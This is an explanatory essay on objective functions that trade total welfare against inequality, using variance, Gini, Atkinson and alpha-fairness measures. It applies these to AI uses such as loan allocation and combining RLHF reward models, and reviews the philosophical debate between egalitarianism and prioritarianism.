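# Maximising a total while limiting its spread: how AI objectives combine aggregate welfare with constraints on inequality and variance

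## Totals, spreads and four ways to combine them

In AI and optimisation generally, an objective is a formula that gives every possible result a single score, so that a computer can search for the highest-scoring result. The simplest objectives add something up, such as income across taxpayers or correct answers across a test. A sum doesn't depend on how the total is distributed, so designers who care about distribution often add a requirement that not too much of the total goes to a few. Welfare economics has long studied such formulas as social welfare functions, which rate a distribution of benefits and harms. AI researchers now use them to divide loan money and to train language models for people who disagree.

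Suppose a designer must choose between two ways to distribute a benefit between two people. In the first, one person receives 1 unit and the other receives 9; in the second, each receives 4. A designer who considers only the total would choose (1, 9), which sums to 10 rather than 8, and one who considers only equality would choose (4, 4). A designer who cares about both has to decide how much of the total to give up for a more even split, and the formulas below differ mainly in where that judgement appears.

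### Measuring the total and the spread

Call the amounts u₁ to uₙ, for n people. Their mean, ū, is the total divided by n. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

variance = (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)²

In (1, 9) the mean is 5 and both amounts lie 4 away from it, so the variance is (16 + 16)/2 = 16. In (4, 4) the mean is 4 and the variance is 0.

The Gini coefficient compares everybody with everybody else. It adds the gaps between all ordered pairs of people and scales the result by the mean:

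G = (1 / (2ūn²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ|

For (1, 9), the two gaps of 8, one in each direction, add up to 16. Dividing by 2 × 5 × 2² = 40 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.4. For (4, 4), the coefficient is 0. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021), a survey of fairness formulas, calls the Gini coefficient by far the best known measure of inequality. Its minimum is 0 and it can approach 1 in large groups, but with two people it cannot exceed 0.5.

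The Gini coefficient divides by the mean, so it does not depend on scale. Doubling both amounts to (2, 18) leaves it at 0.4 but quadruples the variance to 64. Neither measure reflects how well off people are, since both are zero for (4, 4) and for (0.1, 0.1). Chen and Hooker therefore see limited use for an inequality measure on its own.

### The four forms

A designer can combine the demands for a high total and a low spread into one objective in four ways. The constraint form maximises the total among the options whose spread stays under a fixed limit. The penalty form subtracts a fixed multiple of the spread from the total. The product form multiplies the total by a measure of equality, such as one minus the Gini coefficient. The fourth form changes how the amounts are summed. A concave sum applies a function with diminishing increments, such as the square root, to each amount before adding.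 A rank-weighted sum sorts the amounts and gives the lower ones more weight.

| Form | Score of (1, 9) | Score of (4, 4) | Number to choose | (4, 4) comes first when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint: highest total with Gini at most L | 10, if L allows it | 8 | the limit L | L is below 0.4 |
| Penalty: total − c × variance | 10 − 16c | 8 | the weight c | c is above 1/8 |
| Product: total × (1 − Gini) | 6 | 8 | none | always |
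| Concave sum: √u₁ + √u₂ | 4 | 4 | how sharply the function bends | it bends more than the square root |
| Rank-weighted sum: w × lower + (1 − w) × higher | 9 − 8w | 4 | the weight w | w is above 5/8 |

A limit on spread excludes options that exceed it but doesn't favour the more equal of those that remain. With the limit L at 0.4, (1, 9) is allowed, and its total of 10 beats the 9.9 of the nearly even split (4.9, 5).

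The penalty form does give credit for every reduction in spread, but its weight is hard to read. Suppose the benefits are dollars and someone re-enters them as cents. Totals grow a hundredfold and variances ten-thousandfold, so the weight at which (4, 4) overtakes (1, 9) drops from 1/8 to 1/800. With the Gini coefficient as the penalty and dollars as the unit, it would be 5. Chen and Hooker make the general point: where efficiency and equality come in different units, it is unclear what any chosen weight means. (Whether a designer can always swap a limit for some weight is a separate matter, and depends on the shape of the available options.)

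The product has no adjustable weight, but Chen and Hooker show that it is equivalent to a penalty whose weight is fixed in advance. Eisenhandler and Tzur used the product in 2019 to plan food-bank deliveries, and Chen and Hooker rewrite it as the total minus 1/n times the sum of the gaps between pairs of people. For (1, 9) that is 10 − ½ × 8 = 6, as before. It is unclear why this weight should suit other problems. A 2019 study of emergency shelters by Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, which the survey also covers, used the total plus μ times the product, with μ between 0 and 1. That formula gives (1, 9) a score of 10 + 6μ and (4, 4) a score of 8 + 8μ, so it ranks the uneven pair higher for every μ below 1, whereas the product alone ranks the even pair higher, by 8 to 6.

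Rank-weighted sums are used in machine learning. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses one called the generalized Gini welfare function to train software agents that serve several users or goals at once. Its weights are positive, add up to one and strictly decrease from the lowest amount to the highest. Because the weights are positive, raising anybody's amount raises the score. Sorting the amounts makes it irrelevant which person holds which amount, and the decreasing weights mean that a shift from the better off to the worse off raises the score. The drawback is having to justify a weight for each rank, whereas a penalty needs only one number.

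### The power family

Most of the concave sums in this literature belong to a single family, which goes by the name of alpha fairness:

W(u) = (1/(1 − α)) Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1
W(u) = Σᵢ log uᵢ, for α = 1

The parameter α measures inequality aversion. At α = 0 the formula is the plain sum, and (1, 9) beats (4, 4) by 10 to 8. At α = ½ it is twice the sum of square roots, and the two options tie. At α = 1 it is the sum of logarithms, which ranks options in the same order as their products, here 9 for (1, 9) and 16 for (4, 4). Engineers who allocate network capacity call this case proportional fairness, and bargaining theorists call it the Nash solution. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of the worst-off objective, also called maximin, which compares only the lowest values, here 1 for (1, 9) and 4 for (4, 4).

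Chen and Hooker interpret α as setting an exchange rate. If person i has less than person j, a small gain for i makes up for a loss to j that is (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α times as large. At (1, 9), the rate is 1 for the plain sum, 3 at α = ½, 9 at α = 1 and 81 at α = 2. The rate falls as the two amounts get closer, which is why at α = ½ the poorer person's gain of 3 only just balances the richer person's loss of 5.

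*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) writes the family as generalised averages with an exponent p, where p = 1 − α. This puts the scores back into the units of the benefit. For (1, 9) the average is 5 at p = 1, 4 at p = ½, 3 at p = 0, and 1 in the worst-off limit. For (4, 4) it is 4 at every p. Each average is the pair's equally distributed equivalent, which is the amount that, if both people had it, would rank equal to the original pair under the objective.

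High inequality aversion produces some odd results. At α = 1, (3, 3), (1, 9) and (0.001, 9000) all tie because each has a product of 9. Chen and Hooker call this an anomaly that appears only when α is 1 or more and matters in practice only under certain constraints.

The worst-off objective can also greatly reduce total benefit. Suppose a planner has a budget of 10 to divide between a healthy person, who turns each unit of money into 1 unit of benefit, and a gravely ill person, who turns it into 0.01. To make the lowest benefit as high as possible, the planner must spend 9.9 on the ill person, and both end up with about 0.1. Capping the ill person's share at 5 makes things worse, because her benefit falls to 0.05 and, once the healthy person also has 0.05, the score is the same whether or not anyone uses the remaining 4.95.

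### The transfer principle

Economists' standard test for formulas like these is the Pigou–Dalton principle. Moving some benefit from a richer person to a poorer one, without making the poorer one the richer of the two, should never lower the score. In symbols, if uᵢ + ε ≤ uⱼ − ε for some positive ε, then taking ε from j and giving it to i must not lower W; a stricter version requires W to rise. *Fair welfare maximization* (Goel, Meyerson and Weber, 2009) traces the principle to a 1920 paper by Hugh Dalton, which built on a suggestion Arthur Pigou made in 1912.

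Moving 3 units from the richer person in (1, 9) to the poorer gives (4, 6), which has a variance of 1 and a Gini coefficient of 0.1. The total stays at 10, so the plain sum passes only the weak version of the test. The sum of square roots rises from 4 to about 4.45.

The principle does not apply to the step from (1, 9) to (4, 4), because the richer person loses 5 while the poorer gains only 3, so 2 units are lost. Mild conditions on the welfare function cannot settle the choice between these two distributions, as a theorem that Goel and colleagues take from older mathematics shows. It compares running totals, counted from the poorest person up, which are 1 and 10 for (1, 9) and 4 and 8 for (4, 4). One distribution scores at least as high as another under every concave, increasing welfare function that is symmetric between people if and only if none of its running totals is lower. The pair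 (4, 6), with totals of 4 and 10, therefore scores at least as high as both original options under all such functions. But (4, 4) has the higher first total and (1, 9) the higher second, so some of these functions favour (4, 4) and others favour (1, 9). Goel and colleagues conclude that choosing a fair allocation is essentially the same problem as choosing a welfare function.

Chen and Hooker report that Chateauneuf and Moyes objected to the principle because a transfer between two members of a larger population narrows the gap between those two but can widen the gap between them and others. They proposed a weaker condition, in which everyone at or above some level gives an equal share and everyone at or below a lower level receives an equal share.

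### What the amounts can stand for

The same arithmetic applies if 1 and 9 are the average results of two groups, the scores of one answer on two reward signals, or two equally likely outcomes of a gamble, rather than values for two people.

Reward signals come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial. A reward is a number the system receives after an action, and a policy is the rule by which it picks actions in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Conversation has no ready-made reward, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a language model's answers, often by picking the better of two, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. Its predictions become the rewards. A developer with several reward models, perhaps one for each group of raters, has several scores for every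 answer and must combine them. Kim and colleagues list proposals for doing this with the Nash solution, alpha fairness and the worst-off objective.

Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p sometimes leads to a drastically different policy, and they suggest giving decision-makers a short menu of policies instead of one. In a public-health example, where staff had to decide which people to contact on a limited budget, they computed a menu of three. For every p from the plain average to the limit where only the worst-off count, at least one of the three reaches 60% of the best attainable score. The three policies differed considerably in their effects on age and education groups.

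Spread over people can also be confused with spread over chance. Suppose a fair coin decides who gets 9 and who gets 1, so each person gets 5 on average. A designer who averages over the coin first and then applies the worst-off objective gets 5, which beats the score of 4 for giving both people 4. A designer who applies the worst-off objective to each outcome and then averages gets 1. According to Kim and colleagues, averaging first suits a policy that will run many times and accumulate rewards, and averaging last suits cases where a single run matters. Siddique and colleagues average first, and find that policies with some randomness can be fairer than policies without it.

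Another common approach is to maximise the total of one quantity while limiting the spread of another. In *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen and Hooker (2021) study mortgage lending using a German data set of 1,000 people. They train a model on 800 of them to predict who will repay, test it on the other 200, and repeat this five times. Without a fairness constraint, the model rated about 70% of the younger applicants as creditworthy and 82% of the older ones. A common remedy is to maximise predictive accuracy while limiting that gap. The total then counts correct predictions and the limit applies to approval rates, but neither measures what a loan does for the person who gets it.

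Chen and Hooker defined each loan applicant's benefit as the predicted chance of repayment times the amount lent, then divided a fixed budget to maximise a welfare function of those benefits. When they maximised the plain sum, older applicants received a larger share of the money they had requested than younger applicants did. Maximising the sum of logarithms divided the loans more evenly between young and old, although the formula did not include age, and the bank granted a smaller share of the requested money overall. The data set is small and the loan requests were random numbers, so the result is more an illustration than a finding about banks.

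### What a limit offers an overseer

Every form except the plain product requires someone to set a number, and researchers disagree about which kind of number is easier to defend. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Welfare-based Fairness through Optimization*, an earlier version of their mortgage paper, object to the constraint form. They write that maximising efficiency under a limit on inequity gives "no principled way of regulating the trade-off between the two", whereas anyone writing a welfare function has to think about how to balance them. The running example partly supports this objection. Tightening the Gini limit from 0.4 to 0.39 loses 2 of the 10 units, and the designer finds this out only by solving the problem under both limits.

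Still, the objection is weaker than it seems. In their survey, Chen and Hooker admit that it is no more obvious how to justify a particular value of α. They prefer a threshold Δ, measured in the same units as the benefit, that sets how close to the worst-off person someone must be to deserve priority. For two people, the formula is the plain sum when the gap between them is at least Δ, and otherwise twice the lower amount plus Δ. It ranks (4, 4) above (1, 9) once Δ exceeds 2. A threshold is easier to explain to a loan officer than an exponent, but a person still has to choose it. In the final version of the mortgage paper, from July 2022, Chen and Hooker dropped the general complaint and kept only a narrower one, about maximising accuracy under limits on bias.

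An advantage of a constraint is that outsiders can test whether a system meets it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a stated level is a true or false claim about the system, which can be "checked, reported, and contested". If the limit on the Gini coefficient is 0.3 and an auditor measures 0.35, the auditor has found a breach. Knowing only that the designer used c = 0.1 would give the auditor nothing to compare the measurement with. Relaxing a limit is also easier to notice than lowering a penalty weight, which can pass for routine tuning.

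Choosing a fixed weight is also a clumsy way to reach a required level. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. A method that adjusts the weight during training until the limit holds ended at 70% in 15 of 20 settings. They grant that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that works, and they recommend penalties where a quantity is a soft preference with no clear threshold. They also caution that a system can satisfy a limit on its training data and break it on new data, so an overseer who relies on a limit has to keep measuring after the system is in use.

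## When the two kinds of objective are the same

The penalty and product forms have a separate term for inequality, and a concave sum does not. Much of that difference is notation, because a concave sum can be written as a mean reduced by an inequality index, and combining the mean with one of a few inequality measures gives an objective equivalent to a concave sum. But objectives that use the Gini coefficient, the variance or fixed limits can rank outcomes in ways that no concave sum reproduces.

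### From a concave sum to an inequality index

The rewriting uses the equally distributed equivalent, the basis of a measure of inequality that the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in a 1970 paper. Aaberge and colleagues (2017), writing in the *Review of Income and Wealth* after Atkinson's death, call that paper the starting point for the modern analysis of inequality and add that Serge-Christophe Kolm independently put forward similar ideas.

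Take any increasing concave function f and add up f(uᵢ) over n people. If everybody had the same level e, the sum would be n f(e). Setting the two equal gives

n f(e) = Σᵢ f(uᵢ), so e = f⁻¹((1/n) Σᵢ f(uᵢ))

For (1, 9) and the square root, the average root is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so e is 4. Two people at 4 have 8 units between them. By this formula, then, the pair could lose 2 of their 10 units and be no worse off, provided they split the rest evenly. Atkinson's index is the share they could lose:

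A = 1 − e/ū

Here A = 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Rearranging the equation gives e = ū(1 − A), or 5 × 0.8 = 4. For a fixed number of people, e rises exactly when the sum of square roots rises, so the two rank all distributions in the same order. Maximising the sum of square roots therefore also maximises the mean times one minus an inequality index.

The index depends on the function, however. With the power family it varies with the inequality aversion α:

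| α | Equally distributed equivalent of (1, 9) | Atkinson's index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| ½ | 4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| without limit | 1 | 0.8 |

Calculating Atkinson's index requires first choosing α, which sets how much inequality matters. Within the power family, multiplying every amount by the same positive number leaves the index unchanged. At α = ½, the pair (2, 18) has a mean of 10 and gives the same welfare as 8 each, so its index is again 0.2.

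A different function turns the product into a subtraction. According to *Inequality and welfare*, a paper on the axioms behind such measures, Kolm derived Atkinson's index in 1976 by assuming that welfare is the product of equity and efficiency. He also studied an index, now known as Kolm–Pollak, that stays the same when everybody gains the same amount. The function behind it is f(u) = −exp(−κu), where a larger κ means more aversion to inequality. Its equally distributed equivalent is

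e = −(1/κ) ln((1/n) Σᵢ exp(−κuᵢ))

Adding 10 to everybody's welfare adds 10 to e, so the difference K between the mean ū and e does not change. Since e = ū − K, maximising e means maximising the mean minus a penalty on inequality, which is exactly equivalent to maximising a concave sum.

Half of κ times the variance approximates K, the Kolm–Pollak measure of inequality. At κ = 0.1, the Kolm–Pollak formula values the pair (1, 9) the same as 4.22 each, which is 0.78 below the mean of 5, so K is 0.78. The variance penalty is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. The approximation is close only when the differences between people are small compared with 1/κ.

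People can also agree on a concave sum for different reasons. Piacquadio (2016), in *A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism*, describes two readings of a sum that applies a concave function to each person's income. In the standard reading, the function measures how much a person benefits from income, and it is concave because an extra unit benefits someone less if they already have a lot. In the other, which he says Atkinson defended, society chooses the function to express its concern about inequality. If the function is equally concave in both, the two readings rank every income distribution the same way, so a planner's policy choices would not reveal which one they had in mind.

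### From the Gini coefficient to ranks

The reverse journey starts with the mean times one minus the Gini coefficient. For two people with u₁ ≤ u₂, the mean times the Gini coefficient is a quarter of the gap. Subtracting it from the mean leaves (3u₁ + u₂)/4, so a unit counts three times as much for the poorer person as for the richer one. With n people in order from the lowest amount u₍₁₎ to the highest u₍ₙ₎, the formula is

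ū(1 − G) = (1/n²) Σᵢ (2(n − i) + 1) u₍ᵢ₎

For three people the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, from poorest to richest. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021), a working paper from Wellington, fits this rank-weighted sum into Atkinson's scheme. Like Atkinson's index, the Gini coefficient compares the mean with an equally distributed equivalent, but its welfare function weights incomes inversely by rank. Under this formula, the distribution (1, 9) is equivalent to 3 each. Its mean is 5, so the Gini coefficient is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

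No choice of f turns this formula into a concave sum. Every sum of separate terms is separable, which Piacquadio defines to mean that if someone receives the same thing under two allocations, what that person receives does not affect how the two rank. In such a sum, the unaffected person adds the same term to both sides, and it cancels. A rank-weighted sum is not separable because the unaffected person's position affects which weights the others get.

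Suppose two people can have either (1, 9) or (3, 5), while a third keeps the same amount in both cases.

| Formula | Third person has | Score with (1, 9) | Score with (3, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | 0 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| Mean × (1 − Gini) | 10 | 4.67 | 4.44 |
| Sum of square roots | 0 | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| Sum of square roots | 10 | 7.16 | 7.13 |

Moving from (1, 9) to (3, 5) takes 4 from the richer of two people and gives 2 to the poorer. If the third person has nothing, these two are the middle and richest of the three, their weights are in the ratio 3 to 1, and the move raises the score. If the third person has 10, they are the poorest and the middle, the ratio is only 5 to 3, and the move lowers the score. With a sum of square roots, (1, 9) scores 0.03 higher than (3, 5) whatever the third person has.

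Whether this counts against the Gini formula depends on one's view of inequality. The third person's income is relevant if what matters is where people stand relative to each other. The objection is practical as well as philosophical, since a planner choosing between two projects has to know the incomes of people whom neither project affects. Requiring separability leaves little choice of formula. Piacquadio proves, for people with different tastes who receive bundles of goods, that the objective must be a sum of well-being indices if it satisfies separability and five other conditions, including continuity and a version of the transfer principle.

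### Limits, penalties and the multiplier

Limits on spread raise the different problem of whether some penalty would always lead to the same choice. Suppose a planner has three policies, written as (mean, spread): (10, 8), (6, 4) and (5, 0). A spread limit of 4 excludes the first, so the planner chooses (6, 4), which has the higher mean of the remaining two.

A penalty of c per unit of spread gives scores of 10 − 8c, 6 − 4c and 5. The policy (6, 4) beats (5, 0) only if c is below ¼, and it beats (10, 8) only if c is above 1. No value of c meets both conditions, so no such penalty selects the policy that the limit selects. On a graph with spread along the bottom and the mean up the side, a straight line from (5, 0) to (10, 8) passes through a mean of 7.5 at a spread of 4, which is 1.5 above the policy (6, 4). Maximising the mean minus c times the spread is equivalent to moving a line of slope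 c upwards until it reaches the last available point, so it never selects a policy that lies below the line joining two others.

The result depends on how the planner measures spread. A limit of 4 on the spread is the same rule as a limit of 64 on its cube, but penalising the cube is different from penalising the spread. With a weight of 0.01 on the cube, the scores are 4.88, 5.36 and 5, so (6, 4) comes first. No weight on the square would put it first.

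The dent also disappears if the planner can blend policies, which makes the set of options convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. For common measures of spread such as the standard deviation, an equal blend of two policies never has a greater spread than the average of their spreads. An equal blend of (10, 8) and (5, 0) therefore has a mean of 7.5 and a spread of at most 4, which satisfies the limit and beats (6, 4).

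With convex options and a measure of this kind, every limit has a matching penalty, provided at least one option has a spread strictly below the limit. The penalty's weight is the multiplier, which is the rate at which the best attainable mean rises as the limit loosens. Suppose two people can have (4, 4), (1, 9) or anything on the straight line between them, so that the options are (4 − 3t, 4 + 5t) with t from 0 to 1. The mean is 4 + t and the variance is 16t². If the variance is limited to 4, the best choice is t = ½, which gives (2.5, 6.5) and a mean of 4.5. Under a variance limit V, the best attainable mean is 4 + √V/4, which at V = 4 rises by 1/16 per unit of variance. A planner who has no limit but subtracts 1/16 of the variance from the mean maximises 4 + t − t², and also chooses t = ½.

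The limit and the penalty agree only as long as the options stay the same. Suppose the richer person now gains 7 instead of 5 over the full move, making the options (4 − 3t, 4 + 7t). The mean becomes 4 + 2t and the variance 25t². Under the limit of 4, the planner stops at t = 0.4, with (2.8, 6.8). Under the penalty of 1/16, the planner continues to t = 0.64, with about (2.1, 8.5) and a variance of 10.24. The weight would have to rise to 1/10 to bring the variance back to 4. With a fixed weight, the planner accepts more inequality when each unit of it adds more to the total, but a fixed limit prevents this however large the gain in the total would be.

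A limit on the Gini coefficient needs an extra step because the coefficient is a ratio. For n people, it equals the sum of the gaps between pairs, counting each pair once, divided by n times the total. A limit of L therefore caps the sum of the gaps at L × n × the total. Applying a multiplier to this cap and collecting terms leaves the total minus some multiple of the summed gaps. A Gini limit thus works like a rank-weighted sum at the chosen point, but its weights change whenever the options change.

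### When somebody's gain lowers the score

The Pareto condition in economics requires a score to rise whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. Every increasing concave sum meets this condition, but an objective with a variance penalty does not. For example, if the objective is the mean minus half the variance, two people with welfare levels (1, 1) give a score of 1. Raising only one of them to 9 gives a mean of 5 and a variance of 16, so the score falls to 5 − 8 = −3.

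With a variance penalty of ½, if two people start at 1 and only one of them gains, the score rises to a peak of 1.5 when the richer person reaches 3, then falls back to 1 at (1, 5). More generally, when the objective is the mean minus c times the variance, a small gain lowers the score if the person who gains is more than 1/(2c) above the mean. A smaller c raises this threshold but never removes it. The Kolm–Pollak formula with κ = 1 matches a variance penalty of ½ near equality, but it treats (1, 9) as equivalent to 1.69 each and so ranks it above (1, 1), while the variance-penalised score ranks it below. The approximation no longer holds at the distances from the mean where further gains start to lower the variance-penalised score.

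Penalties on gaps are easier to control. In *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, Enflo (2022) considers an objective that subtracts the gaps between every pair of people from the total. For welfare levels (3, 2, 1), the total is 6 and the gaps add up to 4, so the score is 2. If the best-off person gains a unit, the total rises to 7 and the gaps to 6, so the score falls to 1. If that person loses a unit instead, the score rises to 3.

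A score that subtracts a weighted sum of the gaps between people from their total can fall when someone gains, if the weight is too large. An extra unit for the best-off of n people adds 1 to the total and widens n − 1 gaps, so with a weight of c on the gaps it changes the score by 1 − c(n − 1). The score rises whenever anyone gains if c is below 1/(n − 1), which is ½ for three people. The total times one minus the Gini coefficient has a weight of 1/n, which is always below that limit. Enflo's own standard egalitarian formula divides the sum of the gaps by the largest value it could take for the same total, which makes the weight exactly 1/(n − 1). A gain for the best-off person then leaves the score unchanged, and she notes that (1, 1) and (2, 1) both score 2.

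A limit on inequality can also waste gains. Suppose nothing can raise the poorer of two people above 1, but the richer could have anything up to 9. A Gini limit of 0.3 holds the richer person to 4, and the other 5 units go to nobody.

### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers have argued about this kind of waste for decades, mostly without formulas. Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (2000) targets what he calls telic egalitarianism, the view that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. If that view is right, the disappearance of inequality must be "in one way a change for the better", however it comes about. This would be true even if a natural disaster destroyed whatever the better off have beyond everybody else and helped no one. In a harsher case, someone blinds the sighted without restoring anyone else's sight. Parfit reports that many people find the implication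 absurd, and he calls this the Levelling Down Objection.

An egalitarian can answer that equality is one value among several, so levelling down may be better in one way and still much worse overall. Parfit grants that egalitarians who say this need not recommend levelling down, but the objection, as he states it, is that nothing about levelling down is good. Egalitarians can also hold that inequality is objectionable only when it involves injustice, a position he calls deontic egalitarianism. They can then say that the worse off have a claim to be raised up but no claim that others be brought down. However, they must also accept that natural inequalities, such as differences in inborn talent, are not in themselves regrettable.

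Larry Temkin does not accept the objection. In *Equality, Priority, or What?* (Temkin, 2003), he discusses it together with "the slogan", his name for the idea that one situation cannot be worse than another unless it is worse for somebody. If the slogan is false, unfairness between people can make an outcome worse even when no individual has a complaint, and the objection is much weaker.

The matter is simpler for formulas, as Enflo points out, because a score shows only whether an outcome is better overall. By that standard the square-root sum raises no problem. Moving from (1, 9) to (1, 1) cuts Atkinson's index from 0.2 to 0, but the equally distributed equivalent falls from 4 to 1. Someone who values a lower index for its own sake must admit that the move improves one thing, which someone who sees only a sum of square roots need not do, although both rank the outcomes identically. The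 mean minus half the variance is much harder to defend than the view Parfit attacks, because it ranks (1, 1) above (1, 9) overall.

### Equality or priority

Parfit's alternative is to drop equality as a goal and give priority to people who are badly off. He uses an example from Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Parfit assigns the healthy child 20 and the other 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. Nagel thinks it more urgent to help the second child, even though that child gains less. An egalitarian can explain this by the gap between the children. On the priority view, which philosophers now call prioritarianism, benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, regardless of how well off the other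 child is.

Within the power family, choosing the city takes a good deal of inequality aversion. The suburb wins under the plain sum, the square roots and the logarithms, and the city edges ahead only when α is a little below 2. (Parfit warns that such figures suggest more precision than is possible.)

Another of his cases removes the usual side effects of inequality, such as envy and domination. Two halves of the world do not know of each other, and either one half is at 100 and the other at 200, or everybody is at 145. Someone who prefers the equal world because it is equal has to believe that inequality is bad in itself. Someone who prefers it out of concern for the half at 100 does not need that belief. Either way, the preference depends on how strong the concern is. At α = ½, the unequal world is as good as one with everybody at 145.7, which makes it slightly better than the equal world.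 At α = 1, the equivalent level is 141.4, so the equal world is better.

Parfit and Temkin both regard the distinction between equality and priority as important, and Temkin argues that priority is no substitute for equality. In *Equality versus Priority*, part of a symposium in *Economics and Philosophy*, Fleurbaey (2015) doubts that the distinction matters as much as people think. He separates the reasons for a ranking from the ranking itself, and argues that a person can value both equality and separability. Such an egalitarian might rank distributions by a sum of square roots, exactly as a prioritarian would, and differ only in the reason for doing so.

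### Enflo's case for shared formulas

Enflo goes further than Fleurbaey and argues that any formula that suits one theory suits the other. The first of her six arguments is about the concepts themselves. Inequality means that somebody is worse off than somebody else, so changes for worse-off people also change inequality. A critic might reply that in (3, 2, 1), giving the best-off person one more unit widens the gaps as much as giving the worst-off person one more unit narrows them, so an egalitarian should care equally about both ends. Enflo answers that egalitarians also want people to be well off. If the score is the total minus the gaps, a unit gained or lost changes it by 1 for the best-off person and by 3 for the worst-off person.

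Enflo's most formal argument compares two minimal conditions. If two distributions have the same total and differ only in what two people have, an egalitarian formula must rank higher the one in which those two are closer together. A prioritarian formula must rank giving a fixed amount to the worse off of two people above giving it to the better off. She proves that each condition implies the other. For example, (4, 6) and (1, 9) have the same total, and the egalitarian condition ranks (4, 6) higher because the gap is smaller. The prioritarian condition gives the same ranking, because adding 3 to the poorer person in (1, 6) produces (4, 6), while adding 3 to the richer produces (1, 9).

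One might object that closeness within a pair is a poor guide to equality in a larger group. In (8, 8, 1, 1) everyone has the same amount as someone else, which is not true of (8, 5, 4, 1). Enflo replies that the differences between people are still larger overall in the first group, where they add up to 28 against 22. A more serious weakness is that the conditions exclude very little. The mean minus half the variance satisfies both of them, yet it ranks (1, 1) above (1, 9). Enflo restricts her claim to formulas that could serve as measures of social welfare, so she could exclude the variance penalty on that ground, but then her claim depends largely on the restriction.

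The way philosophers have classified the concave sum gives Enflo some support. Several present it as the prioritarian formula, but Amartya Sen and Paul Weirich had earlier presented it as an egalitarian one, and John Broome has done both in different works. Enflo argues that the product of total and equality can be read either way just as easily. The sum of the gaps between people measures both inequality and how far worse-off people fall short of better-off ones.

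Her remaining arguments concern properties that might distinguish the theories. One is the Pareto condition, which Parfit thought a prioritarian must accept and an egalitarian need not. Enflo points out that moderate egalitarians accept it and far outnumber the strong egalitarians who do not. Another is sensitivity to level. The square-root sum is sensitive to level because it falls by 0.03 between (4, 4) and (3, 5), but by only about 0.0002 between (104, 104) and (103, 105). The value given by Enflo's product formula falls by 2 in both cases. She finds that this property also varies within each theory, since Temkin's egalitarianism and Parfit's prioritarianism are sensitive to level, while Iwao Hirose's egalitarianism and Lara Buchak's prioritarianism are not. Buchak takes "worse off" to mean worse off than other people, which leads to a rank-weighted sum, whereas Parfit takes it to mean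 being at a low level.

The last property is separability, and here Enflo has to answer an example from Broome. In her simplified version there are four distributions:

A = (2, 2, 2, 2), B = (4, 1, 2, 2)
C = (2, 2, 1, 1), D = (4, 1, 1, 1)

The last two people have the same amounts in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Under any concave sum, A therefore ranks above B exactly when C ranks above D. But an egalitarian might prefer A to B because A is perfectly equal, and D to C because both are unequal and D has the higher total. Enflo considers this pattern unprincipled, and doubts that it is unique to egalitarians.

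Subtracting one sixth of the gaps from the total reproduces Broome's ranking, with scores of 8 for A, 7.5 for B, 5.33 for C and 5.5 for D. The weight is low enough that a gain to anyone still raises the score. Enflo could still count the formula as prioritarian, since Buchak's version of prioritarianism is not separable either. Enflo's thesis would then survive as a claim about which theories may use which formulas, but the formulas could still rank outcomes differently. She concludes that for practical purposes there is no reason to choose between egalitarianism and prioritarianism, but a planner who accepts this still has to choose between a separable formula and a non-separable one.

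### The argument from gambles

In his symposium paper, *Equality versus Priority*, Broome (2015) defines prioritarianism as having an additively separable value function and egalitarianism as lacking one. He then describes a case with two alternatives, where egalitarians must rank one above the other and prioritarians must rank them equally. Two gambles on a coin toss, each involving two people, form such a pair. In gamble G, both people get 2 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. In gamble H, one person gets 2 and the other gets 1, and the toss determines who gets which.

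A prioritarian who averages the concave sum over the two outcomes of the coin toss values both gambles at f(2) + f(1), and so is indifferent between them. An egalitarian prefers G, because both gambles have an expected total of 3, but H always produces inequality and G never does.

The equally distributed equivalent helps to locate the disagreement. Imagine two planners who both rank sure distributions by the sum of square roots. One averages the sums over the coin and gets 2.41 for both gambles. The other converts each outcome into its equally distributed equivalent before averaging, and gets 1.5 for G and 1.46 for H. They agree about every distribution that is certain and disagree about these gambles, because converting a score preserves the order of outcomes but changes the distances between them. (Averaging each person's amounts first would give everybody 1.5 in both gambles.)

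An egalitarian who averages the sums ranks even gambles as the prioritarian does, a possibility Fleurbaey defends. Under Broome's definition, such a person would not be an egalitarian. But agreement about sure outcomes does not imply agreement about gambles. Enflo's equivalence does not cover gambles, because she compares populations only by their intrinsic properties and treats probability as extrinsic.

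David McCarthy defines the priority view in terms of risk and argues that the view fails on both ethical and conceptual grounds. In *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve use cases involving risk to argue that egalitarian views better respect both the unity of each person's life and the separateness of people.

Broome also worries that prioritarianism may not be intelligible at all. Prioritarians need a scale on which an extra unit is the same benefit to everyone before they can say that the benefit matters more when it goes to the worse off. Parfit openly assumes such a scale and says that some of his questions make no sense without it. Piacquadio's two readings show why the assumption is so important. If the only evidence is a ranking of incomes, one observer can say that income does less for the rich and another that benefits to the rich count for less, and the ranking is consistent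 with both.

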